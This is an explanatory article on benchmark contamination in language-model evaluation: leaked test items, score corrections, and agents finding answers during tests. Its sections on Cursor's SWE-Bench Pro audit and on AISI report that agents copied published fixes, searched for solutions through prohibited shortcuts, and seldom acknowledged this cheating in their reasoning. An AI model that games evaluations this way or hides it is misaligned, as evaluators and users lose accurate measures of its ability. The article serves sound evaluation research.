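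The test can flag items a model never saw and miss items it did see. On WinoGrande, all four models reproduced 13% to 14% of the items, but that benchmark consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word, so a model shown one sentence can write the other without having seen it before. Misses are harder to spot. HumanEval+ contains the same 164 problems as HumanEval, with stricter tests and partly different reference programs. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but only 6.1% counted as leaked because the reference programs had to match too. The test also misses a memorised item if the model doesn't happen to write it out, so the training data may contain benchmark items even when the test finds none.

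### What the Anti-Hack score measures

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* introduces an Anti-Hack score to estimate how much a model's score depends on leaked items. This score counts every item detected as leaked as a wrong answer and leaves the total number of items unchanged. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks drops from 85.2 to 68.6, taking it from first to last among the four models. MiMo drops from 80.0 to 75.0, Hy3 from 79.9 to 78.6 and DeepSeek from 78.0 to 76.5. More than a third of the loss for Hy3 and DeepSeek comes from WinoGrande, where the researchers say the matches are not evidence of leakage.

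Let q be the share of items detected as leaked, a the accuracy on those items and b the accuracy on the rest. Then

ordinary score = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Anti-Hack score = (1 − q) × b

Dividing the Anti-Hack score by 1 − q gives b, the model's accuracy on the items not detected as leaked. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score falls from 91.2 to 17.2 with 80.1% of items leaked, so b is 17.2/19.9, or about 86%. The published figures allow the same calculation for other benchmarks:

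| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base on | Detected as leaked | Ordinary score | Anti-Hack score | Accuracy on leaked items | Accuracy on the rest | Ordinary scores of the other three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2 | 17.2 | 92% | 86% | 71.7 to 85.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6 | 14.2 | 99% | 97% | 88.4 to 95.8 |
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100.0 | 3.7 | 100% | 100% (6 items) | 76.4 to 98.8 |
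| GPQA | 34.6% | 59.2 | 32.8 | 76% | 50% | 47.5 to 50.9 |

The Anti-Hack score equals what ERNIE would have scored without leakage only if the model would have failed every leaked question. That is implausible for GSM8K, where DeepSeek scores 84% with hardly any detected leakage. The Anti-Hack score is therefore a lower bound, provided that undetected leaks didn't help the model. The ordinary score is an upper bound if leakage never lowered the score. Under these assumptions, ERNIE's accuracy on GSM8K without leakage is between 17.2% and 91.2%, and DeepSeek's is between 83.6% and 84.2%.

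Baidu's launch results put ERNIE ahead of the other three models in several areas, according to 智东西's *280B总参数、14B激活！百度开源文心5.5 Flash Base，拿下同尺寸SOTA* (2026). Leakage undermines that claim, but the Anti-Hack averages don't show that ERNIE is the weakest of the four, because its range, from 68.6 to 85.2, contains the full ranges of the other three.

The 86% is a better guess at ERNIE's ability on GSM8K than 17%, and would mean that leakage added about 5 points to the score. But it is based on only about 263 problems, so its 95% interval runs from 82% to 90%. Some of those problems may also have leaked undetected. If 100 had, and the model got them all right, its accuracy on the other 163 would be 78%. The leaked problems may have been harder than the rest, which would make 86% too high an estimate for the whole test, or easier, which would make it too low.

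Training on most of a test set can also raise a model's score on the questions that did not leak. Chai and colleagues tested their contaminated Mistral model on third-level questions, which came from the same source as the leaked ones. It scored 86% on TruthfulQA, against 27% for the clean version. On MMLU the difference was only 7 points. ERNIE's accuracy on undetected items may include a similar gain.

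The GPQA results are stronger evidence that leakage raised the score. ERNIE answered 76% of the leaked questions correctly and 50% of the others, a gap of 26 points (95% interval 17 to 35). Its accuracy on the questions that weren't leaked is about the same as the scores of its three rivals, which reproduced no complete GPQA item. But the 155 leaked questions might be easier. Item-level results could settle this by showing whether the rivals also did better on them.

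### Correcting scores by spiking the training data

Wei and colleagues propose "spiking", in which developers deliberately add some test items to the training data a known number of times and use them to correct the score for the rest. A likelihood test gives each item a raw number, and developers use the spiked items to learn how to convert that number into a probability that the item leaked. Ten examples were enough to learn the conversion, and one learned from spiked Wikipedia passages often worked for benchmarks too.

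The fullest of their corrections also estimates whether the model would have answered correctly without leakage, using another language model's confidence as a guide to the item's difficulty:

corrected score = (1/n) × Σ [ mᵢcᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)yᵢ ]

Here mᵢ is the probability that item i leaked, cᵢ is the probability that a clean model would answer it correctly, and yᵢ is 1 if the tested model answered correctly and 0 otherwise. A correct answer with m = 0.9 and c = 0.4 counts as 0.46 instead of 1. The formula gives the Anti-Hack score if m is 1 for every detected item and 0 for all others, and c is always 0.

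Wei and colleagues used the paired Hubble models to compare corrected scores with the right answer, which is the clean model's score. They repeatedly drew tests of 500 MMLU questions, 30% of which had leaked. The table gives the typical error in points. "Reducing weight" means counting an item less the more likely it is to have leaked.

| Leaked items | No correction | Reducing weight | Full correction |
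|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Easy, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| Hard, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

The score had little error to correct when the training data contained only one copy of each leaked item. When it contained many copies of randomly chosen items, the full correction removed most of the error. The full correction did much worse when leakage depended on difficulty. Correcting the score made it far less accurate if the leaked questions were easy, because the model would have got most of them right anyway. If they were hard, the full correction halved the error, leaving 15 points. A developer would therefore need to know something about which items leaked before trusting a corrected score.

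The simulation covers only exact copies. Spiking also requires the developer's cooperation, because the developer has to add the items before training. If the developer then published the list of spiked items, outsiders with access to the model's probabilities could make their own corrections without seeing the rest of the training data.

### Recall of hidden test rules

On agent benchmarks, the grader's rules can leak as well as the questions and answers. Terminal-Bench checks an agent's work with tests that the agent can't see. In November 2026, R40 Research reported that in 23.3% of its attempts, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules found only in those hidden tests, as if they had been part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, did this in none of its attempts.

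*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the check on Terminal-Bench 4.0, using a model as judge to identify such rules. It found candidates on 9 of 63 tasks for K3.1 Pro and 1 of 63 for K3. If the two models were equally prone to this, a split as uneven as 9 to 1 would occur about one time in fifty. The paper also started the models' reasoning for them with a request to list their instructions, which produced candidates on 34 of 66 tasks for K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 for K3. On a task that asked for a harmony in the style of Bach, K3.1 Pro listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, though the task mentions none of them.

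A model could guess some of these rules, since vocal ranges follow musical convention, and K3's results indicate roughly how often that happens. R40 also found that K3.1 Pro kept following a hidden rule after the testers edited a task to contradict it, which guessing is less likely to explain. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, which suggests that the rules entered during post-training.

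The digit reader is graded only against the correct digit, so a leaked grading rule would be a leaked answer. A leaked rule can help an agent even when the answer hasn't leaked. In one Terminal-Bench task on radioactivity in food, K3.1 Pro considered adding a correction to its calculation but left it out because of a prohibition that was not in its instructions. The hidden test accepted the result. Neither check measured how many points such recall adds to the model's overall score.

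## Checking whether the system found the answers during the test

A model that never saw a benchmark's answers in training can still find them if it has tools during the evaluation. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) introduced a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified as "contamination-resistant", with code that models had not yet seen. That was a defence against leakage through training. But the tasks come from real software projects whose developers have already published the required changes, and an agent that can reach the web or the project's later history can look them up.

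CAISI, the centre within NIST that evaluates AI models, calls such run-time leakage "solution contamination". In November 2025 it reported that websites may host the benchmark, the original fix or a write-up of the solution, and that the test environment may contain later versions of the code or leftover solution files. In CAISI's own tests, agents found the answer to a hacking challenge in a configuration file where someone had left it by accident. This leakage doesn't depend on the training data, so it can affect even a benchmark written after the model's release.

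### How run-time leakage differs from target leakage

The nearest equivalent in ordinary modelling is target leakage, as in the model that predicted rain from the fact that the day was rainy. Suppose each MNIST image had its label marked by one of ten lit pixels along the edge. The linear classifier would rely on those pixels and score close to 100% on the test images, which carry the same marks. It could fail badly on ordinary handwriting, which has no marks. Like the weather in the tank photographs, the marks violate the requirement that the test items come from the cases the reader cares about.

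CAISI's definition rests on the same idea, that the agent uses information beyond what "would be available in the realistic setting". For example, a programmer fixing a new bug can't copy the fix, because nobody has written it yet.

The digit reader, however, uses only the pixels it receives, and it relies on the marks only because its training images had them too. An analyst can find the leak by checking the input variables, then delete those that reveal the answer and refit the model. But an agent can find the answer by searching during the test, even if the answer isn't in its prompt and the agent has had no practice with that particular leak. Its inputs depend on what it searches for, so the evaluator can't list them in advance, and two agents taking the same test may see different information.

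The warning about target leakage therefore still applies, but in a different form. Leakage during the test is easier to fix than leakage during training, because the evaluator can block the routes to the answer and run the same model again. Removing training-time leakage would mean training a new model.

### Cursor's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, measured run-time leakage in mid-2026. Cursor built an AI auditor and had it read 731 SWE-Bench Pro runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at "max" effort. The auditor saw the task description and everything the agent did, but not whether the run had passed. It judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. In 57% of all runs, the agent had found the accepted change or the corrected file on the public web and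 copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it had taken the fix from the later project history.

Cursor then reran the benchmark in a stricter harness that removed the project's history before the agent started, restored it only for scoring, and blocked network access except to approved sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6's score changed by less than one percentage point.

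The 63% is much larger than the 14-point drop because a model can often solve a task whose answer it looked up. If the audited runs are the ones behind the 87.1% score, about 637 succeeded, and about 401 of those retrieved the fix. That is 55% of all tasks. The stricter harness cost Opus 4.8 a net 103 successes, so it could apparently solve about three quarters of the 401 tasks without the published fix. In general,

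inflation = r × d

where r is the share of tasks on which the system finds the answer, and d is how far its accuracy on those tasks falls when it can't. Here r is 0.55 and d is about 0.26, which gives 14 points. Counting every retrieved fix as a failure, as the Anti-Hack score does with leaked items, would have put Opus 4.8 at 32%.

The 14-point drop is only a proxy for leakage. The strict harness also stops the agent from reading online documentation or following links in the task description, so some of the drop may come from losing legitimate help. But package sites may carry newer releases that contain the fix, and the model may remember a fix from training, so even 73% could be too high. Jain also notes that the model tried to find the answer more often when the prompt told it to keep working without stopping.

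Jain gives no error rate for the auditor. Cursor also has a commercial interest, since it sells Composer 2.5 and recommends its own benchmark, CursorBench, as an alternative. But Composer 2.5 had the largest drop in the study, and Cursor says it does not consider that model's standard SWE-Bench Pro score reliable.

Successful lookups seem to have been much rarer in earlier models. When CAISI searched its older logs of SWE-bench Verified runs with web access, it found that OpenAI's o3 had solved 2 of 498 tasks by reading newer versions of the code. It found no such successes by the other models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. The two studies used different benchmarks and auditing tools, so comparing them doesn't reliably show how fast successful lookups have increased.

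### How leakage changes a ranking

Cursor also compared 18 configurations on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in several programming languages. Six of them appear here, with scores in percent:

| Configuration | Standard harness | Strict harness | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16 | 82.03 | 9.1 |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80 | 80.47 | 4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15 | 71.60 | 7.5 |
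| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00 | 75.20 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80 | 74.40 | 3.4 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33 | 76.06 | 0.3 |

A drop of 3 or 4 points is within the run-to-run variation that Bjarnason and colleagues found on SWE-bench Verified. But all 18 configurations scored lower in the strict harness, which would be very unlikely by chance.

The drops are unequal, so they change comparisons between models. Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the standard harness and by 6.0 in the strict one, so more than half of the apparent progress between them disappears. Composer 2.5 goes from 2.8 points ahead of Opus 4.6 to 4.5 points behind it.

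Jain concludes that newer, more sophisticated models look up answers far more often, although the GPT models did not show this increase. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model in its cybersecurity tests attempted prohibited shortcuts, and that searching the internet for solutions was a common one. Unlike Jain, AISI found that the rate of attempts did not clearly rise or fall with capability. It suspects that the rate depends largely on how developers train their models.

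### Repeating the comparison in other harnesses

Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, ran a similar comparison on SWE-Bench Pro at Amazon's AWS AI Labs. They kept internet access off throughout and removed only the later project history. The scores of ten of the 13 proprietary models changed by about a percentage point or less. The other three dropped more, with Opus 4.6 falling from 57.5% to 50.6%, Sonnet 4.6 from 53.7% to 50.0%, and GPT-5.4 from 59.9% to 56.6%.

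The score of Qwen3-Coder Next, an open-weight model, fell the most, from 57.8% to 43.4%. Its developer had published a score of 44.3%. With the full history in place, the AWS harness therefore seemed to beat the published score by 13.5 points, but this gain disappeared once the researchers removed the leak.

Opus 4.6 lost almost 7 points in the AWS study but less than one in Cursor's, even though Cursor closed more routes to the answer. The two studies used different harnesses and prompts, and Gupta and colleagues found that a prompt can change a score substantially. When they instructed Qwen3.6 27B to consult the project history before editing, it scored 66.8%. It scored 51.4% with the normal prompt and 49.7% with the later history removed. Readers therefore can't subtract the drop measured in one report from a score in another.

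Other groups have found the same leak. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) removed later history from the 300 Multilingual tasks and kept the harness fixed. None of the eight models scored higher afterwards, and Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points and Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0. *GameLogicBench* (2026) allowed network access on tasks drawn from existing game code, and four of five configurations retrieved the original source.

### Search-time contamination

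Question-and-answer benchmarks can leak in the same way when a model searches the web. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, tested three of Perplexity's search agents on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. This happened on about 3.4% of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, 1% from SimpleQA and 2% to 4% from GPQA. Some people who re-uploaded the benchmarks had removed the canary strings.

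The agents did better on the contaminated exam questions than on the rest, but those questions might have been easier. Han and colleagues therefore blocked Hugging Face and asked the contaminated questions again. Accuracy fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, contamination inflated the score on Humanity's Last Exam by 0.034 × 0.15, or about half a percentage point.

This figure covers only one website. When the researchers limited searches to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA also fell, which suggests that later copies or discussions of the questions had helped. The date filter was imperfect because some pages lack the information it relied on.

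Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked at exam sites and forums as well as Hugging Face. Most of their evidence comes from one agent, Tongyi Deep Research, on six medical benchmarks. On MedMCQA, which draws on Indian medical entrance exams, the agent retrieved the answer for 24% of the questions. Their figures imply that it got 95% of those right and 85% of the others. If the two groups were equally hard, leakage added about 2.4 percentage points to its score.

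Wang and colleagues report that scores were inflated by up to 4% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. But the agent retrieved explicit answers to only three of them, which can account for at most 2 percentage points. The 4% figure also depends on which questions led the agent to benchmark-related sites, and those questions may have been easier or harder than the rest.

A system can find many of the answers during a test without its score rising much. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. It scored 99% with search and 97% without. In the formula, r is 0.60, but d can be only about 0.03 because the model already answered nearly all the questions correctly without search.

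### When looking something up is part of the ability

Whether a lookup counts as leakage depends on what the score is meant to predict. CAISI argues that the evaluator's intent matters for validity, whether or not the model understood that it was breaking a rule. An agent that looks up a fact in an encyclopedia is doing what its users want, but one that finds the benchmark's answer key has shown little about how it would handle their questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, search roughly tripled the score of Perplexity's Deep Research agent. Blocking Hugging Face removed only a modest part of that gain, so it would be a mistake to treat all of it as leakage.

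A coding score can be useful for one purpose and misleading for another. A company that runs an old version of a program may want an agent that finds the existing fix, so Opus 4.8's 87.1% is the more relevant figure. For faults that nobody has fixed yet, 73.0% is a better guide.

Blocking every route to the answers can also block information that agents have good reason to use. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) bans web retrieval in coding tests, although some task descriptions link to pages or images that the agent can't see without it. CAISI decided to run coding tests fully offline, but it allows package installation and selected websites in cybersecurity tests, where it had seen agents consult documentation for legitimate reasons.

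### What to look for in a report

A report should state what the agent could access during the test. Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified without network access and removes all project history after the original issue. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a looser policy that hides the history and blocks GitHub, the site that hosts most of the code. It warns that stronger models may find other ways around the controls. Blocking particular sites leaves the rest of the web open, so allowing only listed sites is stricter. Without these details, readers may compare scores from tests run under different conditions. CAISI allowed internet access when it ran SWE-bench Verified, and it learned that other evaluators ran the benchmark offline only when it read their posted transcripts.

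Readers should also check whether anyone audited the transcripts, and how. Asking the model whether it cheated is not enough, because in AISI's experiments, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. Automated auditors also miss cases. On one medical benchmark, Wang and colleagues' detector found 83% of the leaks that human annotators had confirmed. AISI treats its monitor's counts as lower bounds and reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results.

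The most useful evidence is a pair of scores, with and without access to the answers, from the same tasks, prompt and budget. Switching to another benchmark doesn't provide this comparison. In June 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro in its coding index because some models had copied fixes from project history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73. But the replacement has different tasks, and OpenAI considers about 30% of the old ones faulty, so we can't tell from the new ranking how much the leak had mattered.

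## Allowing for training aimed at the benchmark

A developer can keep every test question out of the training data and still prepare a model for a particular benchmark, for instance by adding thousands of other questions in the same format or rewriting ordinary text as questions and answers. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. In late 2023, developers began to describe such practices in their technical reports. The developers of Qwen 1.5 mixed instruction data into pre-training, and those of StableLM 2 reworked some of their text to resemble question answering. Google and Meta chose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by checking how trial models did on benchmarks.

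### Why this breaks no classical rule

The Hoeffding bound requires test items that the model has not seen and that were not used to choose it. Training on similar material breaks neither condition. Ordinary machine learning relies on such training. MNIST's training digits, for example, are useful because they resemble its test digits. The test score of a model trained this way is a valid estimate of its accuracy on new items of the same kind.

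The problem arises when we compare models. Entrants to older benchmarks normally trained on the same data, so a higher score was evidence of a better method, but frontier developers each choose their own data. If one team had trained its digit reader on a million extra digits, its test score would still be accurate, but its lead over its rivals might come entirely from the extra data. The gap between two scores is the sum of a difference in underlying ability and a difference in preparation, and we can't tell from the scores alone how much each contributes.

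This is a variant of overfitting, because the model has adapted to a kind of task rather than to particular items. A test with unseen items exposes ordinary overfitting, but a model trained on the test task also does well on new items of the same form. Its advantage shrinks only when someone tests the same ability in another form, or when the models it is compared with are also trained on the task. A longer test doesn't help, since the extra items have the same form.

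### Newer and older models at equal computation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the effect on 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They used two of the most prominent benchmarks of the time, MMLU for knowledge and GSM8K for school mathematics. They estimated the computation behind each model as 6 × parameters × training tokens. By this formula, Llama 2 70B, trained on 2 trillion tokens, took 8.4 × 10²³ operations, and the much smaller Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion, took 7.2 × 10²³. They then fitted this equation to the scores:

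A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy, C is training computation and r is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25% on MMLU's four-option questions. The constant c marks the amount of computation below which models do no better than guessing, and α is the rate at which accuracy improves above that amount. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for earlier ones, so θ is how much more accurate newer models are, on average, than older ones trained with the same computation.

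The advantage was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Both differences were statistically significant with standard errors clustered by model family. Taken at face value, they suggest that developers had learned to get far more out of each unit of computation.

The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same task data before testing them again. They used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved a great deal, often making double-digit gains after starting at the level of random guessing, while newer ones improved little. The newer models' advantage became small and statistically insignificant on both benchmarks (θ = −0.5 points on MMLU).

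Fine-tuning can also damage a model. Several newer models got worse at the standard learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, so the researchers lowered the rate for those models. As a further check on MMLU, they gave each newer model whichever of five learning rates suited it best and kept the older models' settings unchanged. This moved θ only from −0.5 to +0.5 points.

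They also created the gap artificially by fine-tuning only some of the older models. Those models then outperformed the other older models by slightly more than newer models had outperformed older ones. The lead disappeared after both groups were fine-tuned further. Preparation is therefore enough to produce a gap of this size, though that doesn't prove it produced the original one. The causal argument also assumes that fine-tuning after pre-training has much the same effect as mixing task data into pre-training, and that every model gets enough fine-tuning for earlier differences in preparation to stop mattering.

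### Changing the form of the question

Another experiment on the same models separates format from knowledge. MMLU questions normally list four lettered options, and the model answers with a letter. In a "cloze" test, the prompt omits the options, and the harness selects the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question.

With cloze scoring, the newer models' advantage on MMLU was small and not significant. ARC Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense) normally use cloze scoring, and newer models had no significant advantage there either. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote these two benchmarks in MMLU's usual format, newer models had an advantage about as large as the one on MMLU in that format. Fine-tuning every model on the MMLU practice questions removed this advantage.

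Leaked MMLU items can't easily explain this pattern, because the gap also appeared on other benchmarks when they used the lettered format. Newer models had become better at answering multiple-choice questions, and there was little sign that they knew more.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because training on six hundred thousand mathematics problems may teach a model both mathematics and the benchmark's format. If so, the newer models' 19-point lead reflected better school mathematics, and the older models caught up by learning the same material. Equal scores after equal training show that a model can gain those points with little training, but they don't show that the newer models had no real advantage beforehand.

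### Emergence at smaller scales

The adjustment also affects emergence, the apparent jump in ability when models pass a certain size. On MMLU, older models scored close to 25% until training computation reached about 10²² operations, roughly the scale of the model Pythia 6.9B, and then improved quickly. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice questions, they began improving at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, the scale of Pythia 410M and about one-seventeenth of the earlier threshold.

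The scores also became more predictable. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of computation explained 63% of the variation among these models before fine-tuning and 95% afterwards. An earlier explanation of emergence was all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for small improvements in a model's probabilities until they change its answer to the right one. But on MMLU the jump remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the Brier score, which does give credit for such improvements. The smaller models seem to have already had some of the knowledge but been unable to express it as a multiple-choice letter.

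### Rankings after equal preparation

Unequal preparation also affects which models rank higher. After all 56 models were given the same fine-tuning, they moved by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved by 21.

If preparation differs from benchmark to benchmark, rankings should disagree, and equal preparation should bring them closer together. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned every model separately for every benchmark, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ:

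τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Without fine-tuning, the average τ between two benchmarks was 0.52, so they ranked roughly one pair of models in four in opposite orders. With fine-tuning, the average was 0.76, or about one pair in eight. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics benchmarks, which one would expect to agree anyway, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

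Agreement alone doesn't show that the new rankings are right, since heavy fine-tuning might erase real differences between models. Zhang and colleagues have some evidence against this. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how well each model predicted text written in 2025, after all the models had been released. Among base models, that ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (τ = 0.78), so the fine-tuning seems to have revealed differences that already existed. Among instruction-tuned models, the agreement was much weaker (τ = 0.51). No model in the study had more than 14 billion parameters, and most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, so it's unclear how far the result extends to frontier agents.

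The choice of practice data can distort the adjusted scores too. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four sources. Its accuracy on 500 competition problems varied by over 16% depending on the source.

Wang and Heckel therefore devised a method that needs no separate training set. The model first trains on one question with a known answer, to learn the format. It then attempts the benchmark's own questions many times, and reinforcement learning rewards the attempts that agree with its most common answer. This second step doesn't use the correct answers. Training on the test questions still looks suspect, so they also trained models on half of a benchmark and tested them on the other half. Scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

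They applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions that various groups had trained further to improve its reasoning. Those versions had reported scores averaging 27 points above the original's, but the difference almost vanished once all the models had received the same training for the benchmark. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a stronger model's output, kept a consistent lead. The adjustment therefore doesn't remove every difference, and a lead that remains after it is better evidence of ability than the raw score.

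### Why outsiders can seldom adjust closed models

All these methods change a model's weights, but most people who test a closed model can only send it prompts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some commercial providers don't easily allow fine-tuning, and argue that the providers are at fault. That may be fair, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to compare two published scores today.

Access alone would not be enough, because many benchmarks no longer come with training data, and practice material for long agent tasks is expensive to produce. If a developer has trained on a large private collection of such tasks, outsiders may have nothing comparable for training rival models. Fine-tuning also takes a lot of computing. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues needed about 10,000 hours on high-end graphics processors to fine-tune their models, compared with 400 hours to test them, and their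 largest model had only 70 billion parameters.

Putting worked examples in the prompt requires no access to the weights, but it is a much weaker form of preparation. The 7-point and 19-point gaps appeared even though every prompt contained five worked examples.

### Altered coding tasks

An outsider can still change the tasks. Gavin Lo and Justin Lo did this in October 2026 with MaxxBench, which is based on the coding benchmark DeepSWE. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE has 113 tasks set in 91 open-source projects. Its makers wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so no published fix exists. MaxxBench changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 of these tasks, for example by requiring lowercase filenames, and updates the tests to match.

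In November 2026 the researchers behind *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison with two models in a single harness:

| | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kimi-K3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 75.8% | 83.8% |
| Altered tasks | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| Drop (points) | 13.3 | 15.8 |

Each model attempted every original task four times and every altered task twice. If we ignore the repeats and treat the two sets of tasks as unrelated, the standard errors of the drops are 6.9 and 6.3 points. The actual standard errors are smaller, because averaging over attempts reduces the noise and each altered task has a matching original. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the drops. The researchers suggest that frontier models may be overfitting to specific benchmarks.

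But the altered tasks might simply be harder. Let h be the drop that the extra difficulty would cause in any model of similar skill, and b the part of a model's original score that came from preparation and doesn't carry over. Then

drop = h + b

If h is 10 points, preparation added 3.3 points to DeepSeek's score and 5.8 to Kimi's. If h is 13.3, it added nothing to DeepSeek's score and 2.5 points to Kimi's. The data determine only the difference between these two effects, and that difference of 2.5 points is about two tasks out of 89, too few to rule out chance. Kimi also scores higher than DeepSeek on both versions.

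Difficulty alone can easily cause drops of this size. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is a deliberately harder successor to the company's earlier coding benchmark. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average, and the grading is stricter. All six models for which Cognition compares the two versions scored lower on the new one:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop (points) |
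|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |

SWE-2 fell from third place to last. Training aimed narrowly at the older tasks could explain the drop, but so could a weakness on large changes, which the older tasks didn't test.

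To estimate h for MaxxBench, one could test a model whose training ended before DeepSWE appeared. It can't have been trained for those tasks, so its whole drop in score would come from difficulty. It should score about as well as the tested models on the originals, because harder tasks don't lower the scores of strong and weak models by the same number of points. Having skilled programmers attempt both versions would be a similar check. A new benchmark could use a cleaner design. Its creators would write two versions of every task, toss a coin to decide which one to publish, and keep the other secret. The two sets would then be equally hard on average, so if later models did clearly better on the published versions, the extra points would have to come from publication.

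Even with such a control, altered tasks would detect only narrow preparation. The newer models' skill with lettered options carried over to science and common-sense questions they had no special reason to know. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of tasks like DeepSWE's should still do well when a filename changes. If MaxxBench's tasks are no harder than the originals, a large drop suggests that the model depends on the particular tasks, perhaps because it trained on leaked items or close copies. A model that scores equally well on both versions may still lead because it had more practice at this kind of task.

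### When training for the test is progress

Users want some of this training. If a benchmark consists of the work they need done, a model that has practised that work is more useful to them, and it would be odd to mark it down for that. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues themselves regard the practice as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They compare it with training at high altitude, which gave runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers didn't ban it, and athletes came to see it as an excellent way to prepare.

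*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) provides experimental support for this view. The researchers ranked web documents by their similarity to practice questions from ten benchmarks and pre-trained models on the top-ranked tenth of the text, after removing overlaps with the test questions. In a study of more than 500 models, this method matched the accuracy of a strong existing data filter with less than half the computation. Scores improved on nine of the ten benchmarks, but the models lost some of their broader capabilities.

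The researchers then selected documents that resembled 39 other benchmarks. The resulting models still matched or beat those trained on the existing filter's data on the original ten benchmarks, which this selection had not targeted. Preparing for a wide range of tasks thus produced ability that carried over to new ones, while preparing for ten benchmarks partly traded one ability for another. Readers of published results can similarly check whether a model's lead also appears on benchmarks that its developer had little reason to target.

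The defence therefore holds when the score is used to forecast how the model, as delivered, will do on tasks like the benchmark's. It is strongest for coding benchmarks whose tasks resemble real jobs, provided the skill survives the small changes that real jobs bring. It is weak for MMLU, because few people need a model to answer multiple-choice questions and the score is cited as evidence of knowledge. It fails when the score is used to show that one developer has found a better way to build models. On the measure used by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, preparing models equally cut the apparent gain in performance per unit of computation since November 2023 to about a sixth of its original size.

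Even for a single pair of models, the answer can depend on the buyer's plans. A school that wants to use a mathematics model as it comes should care about the 27-point gap between the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its further-trained versions. A company that will first train the model on its own problems could probably start from the original and lose very little.

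## Correcting for the best of many variants and benchmarks

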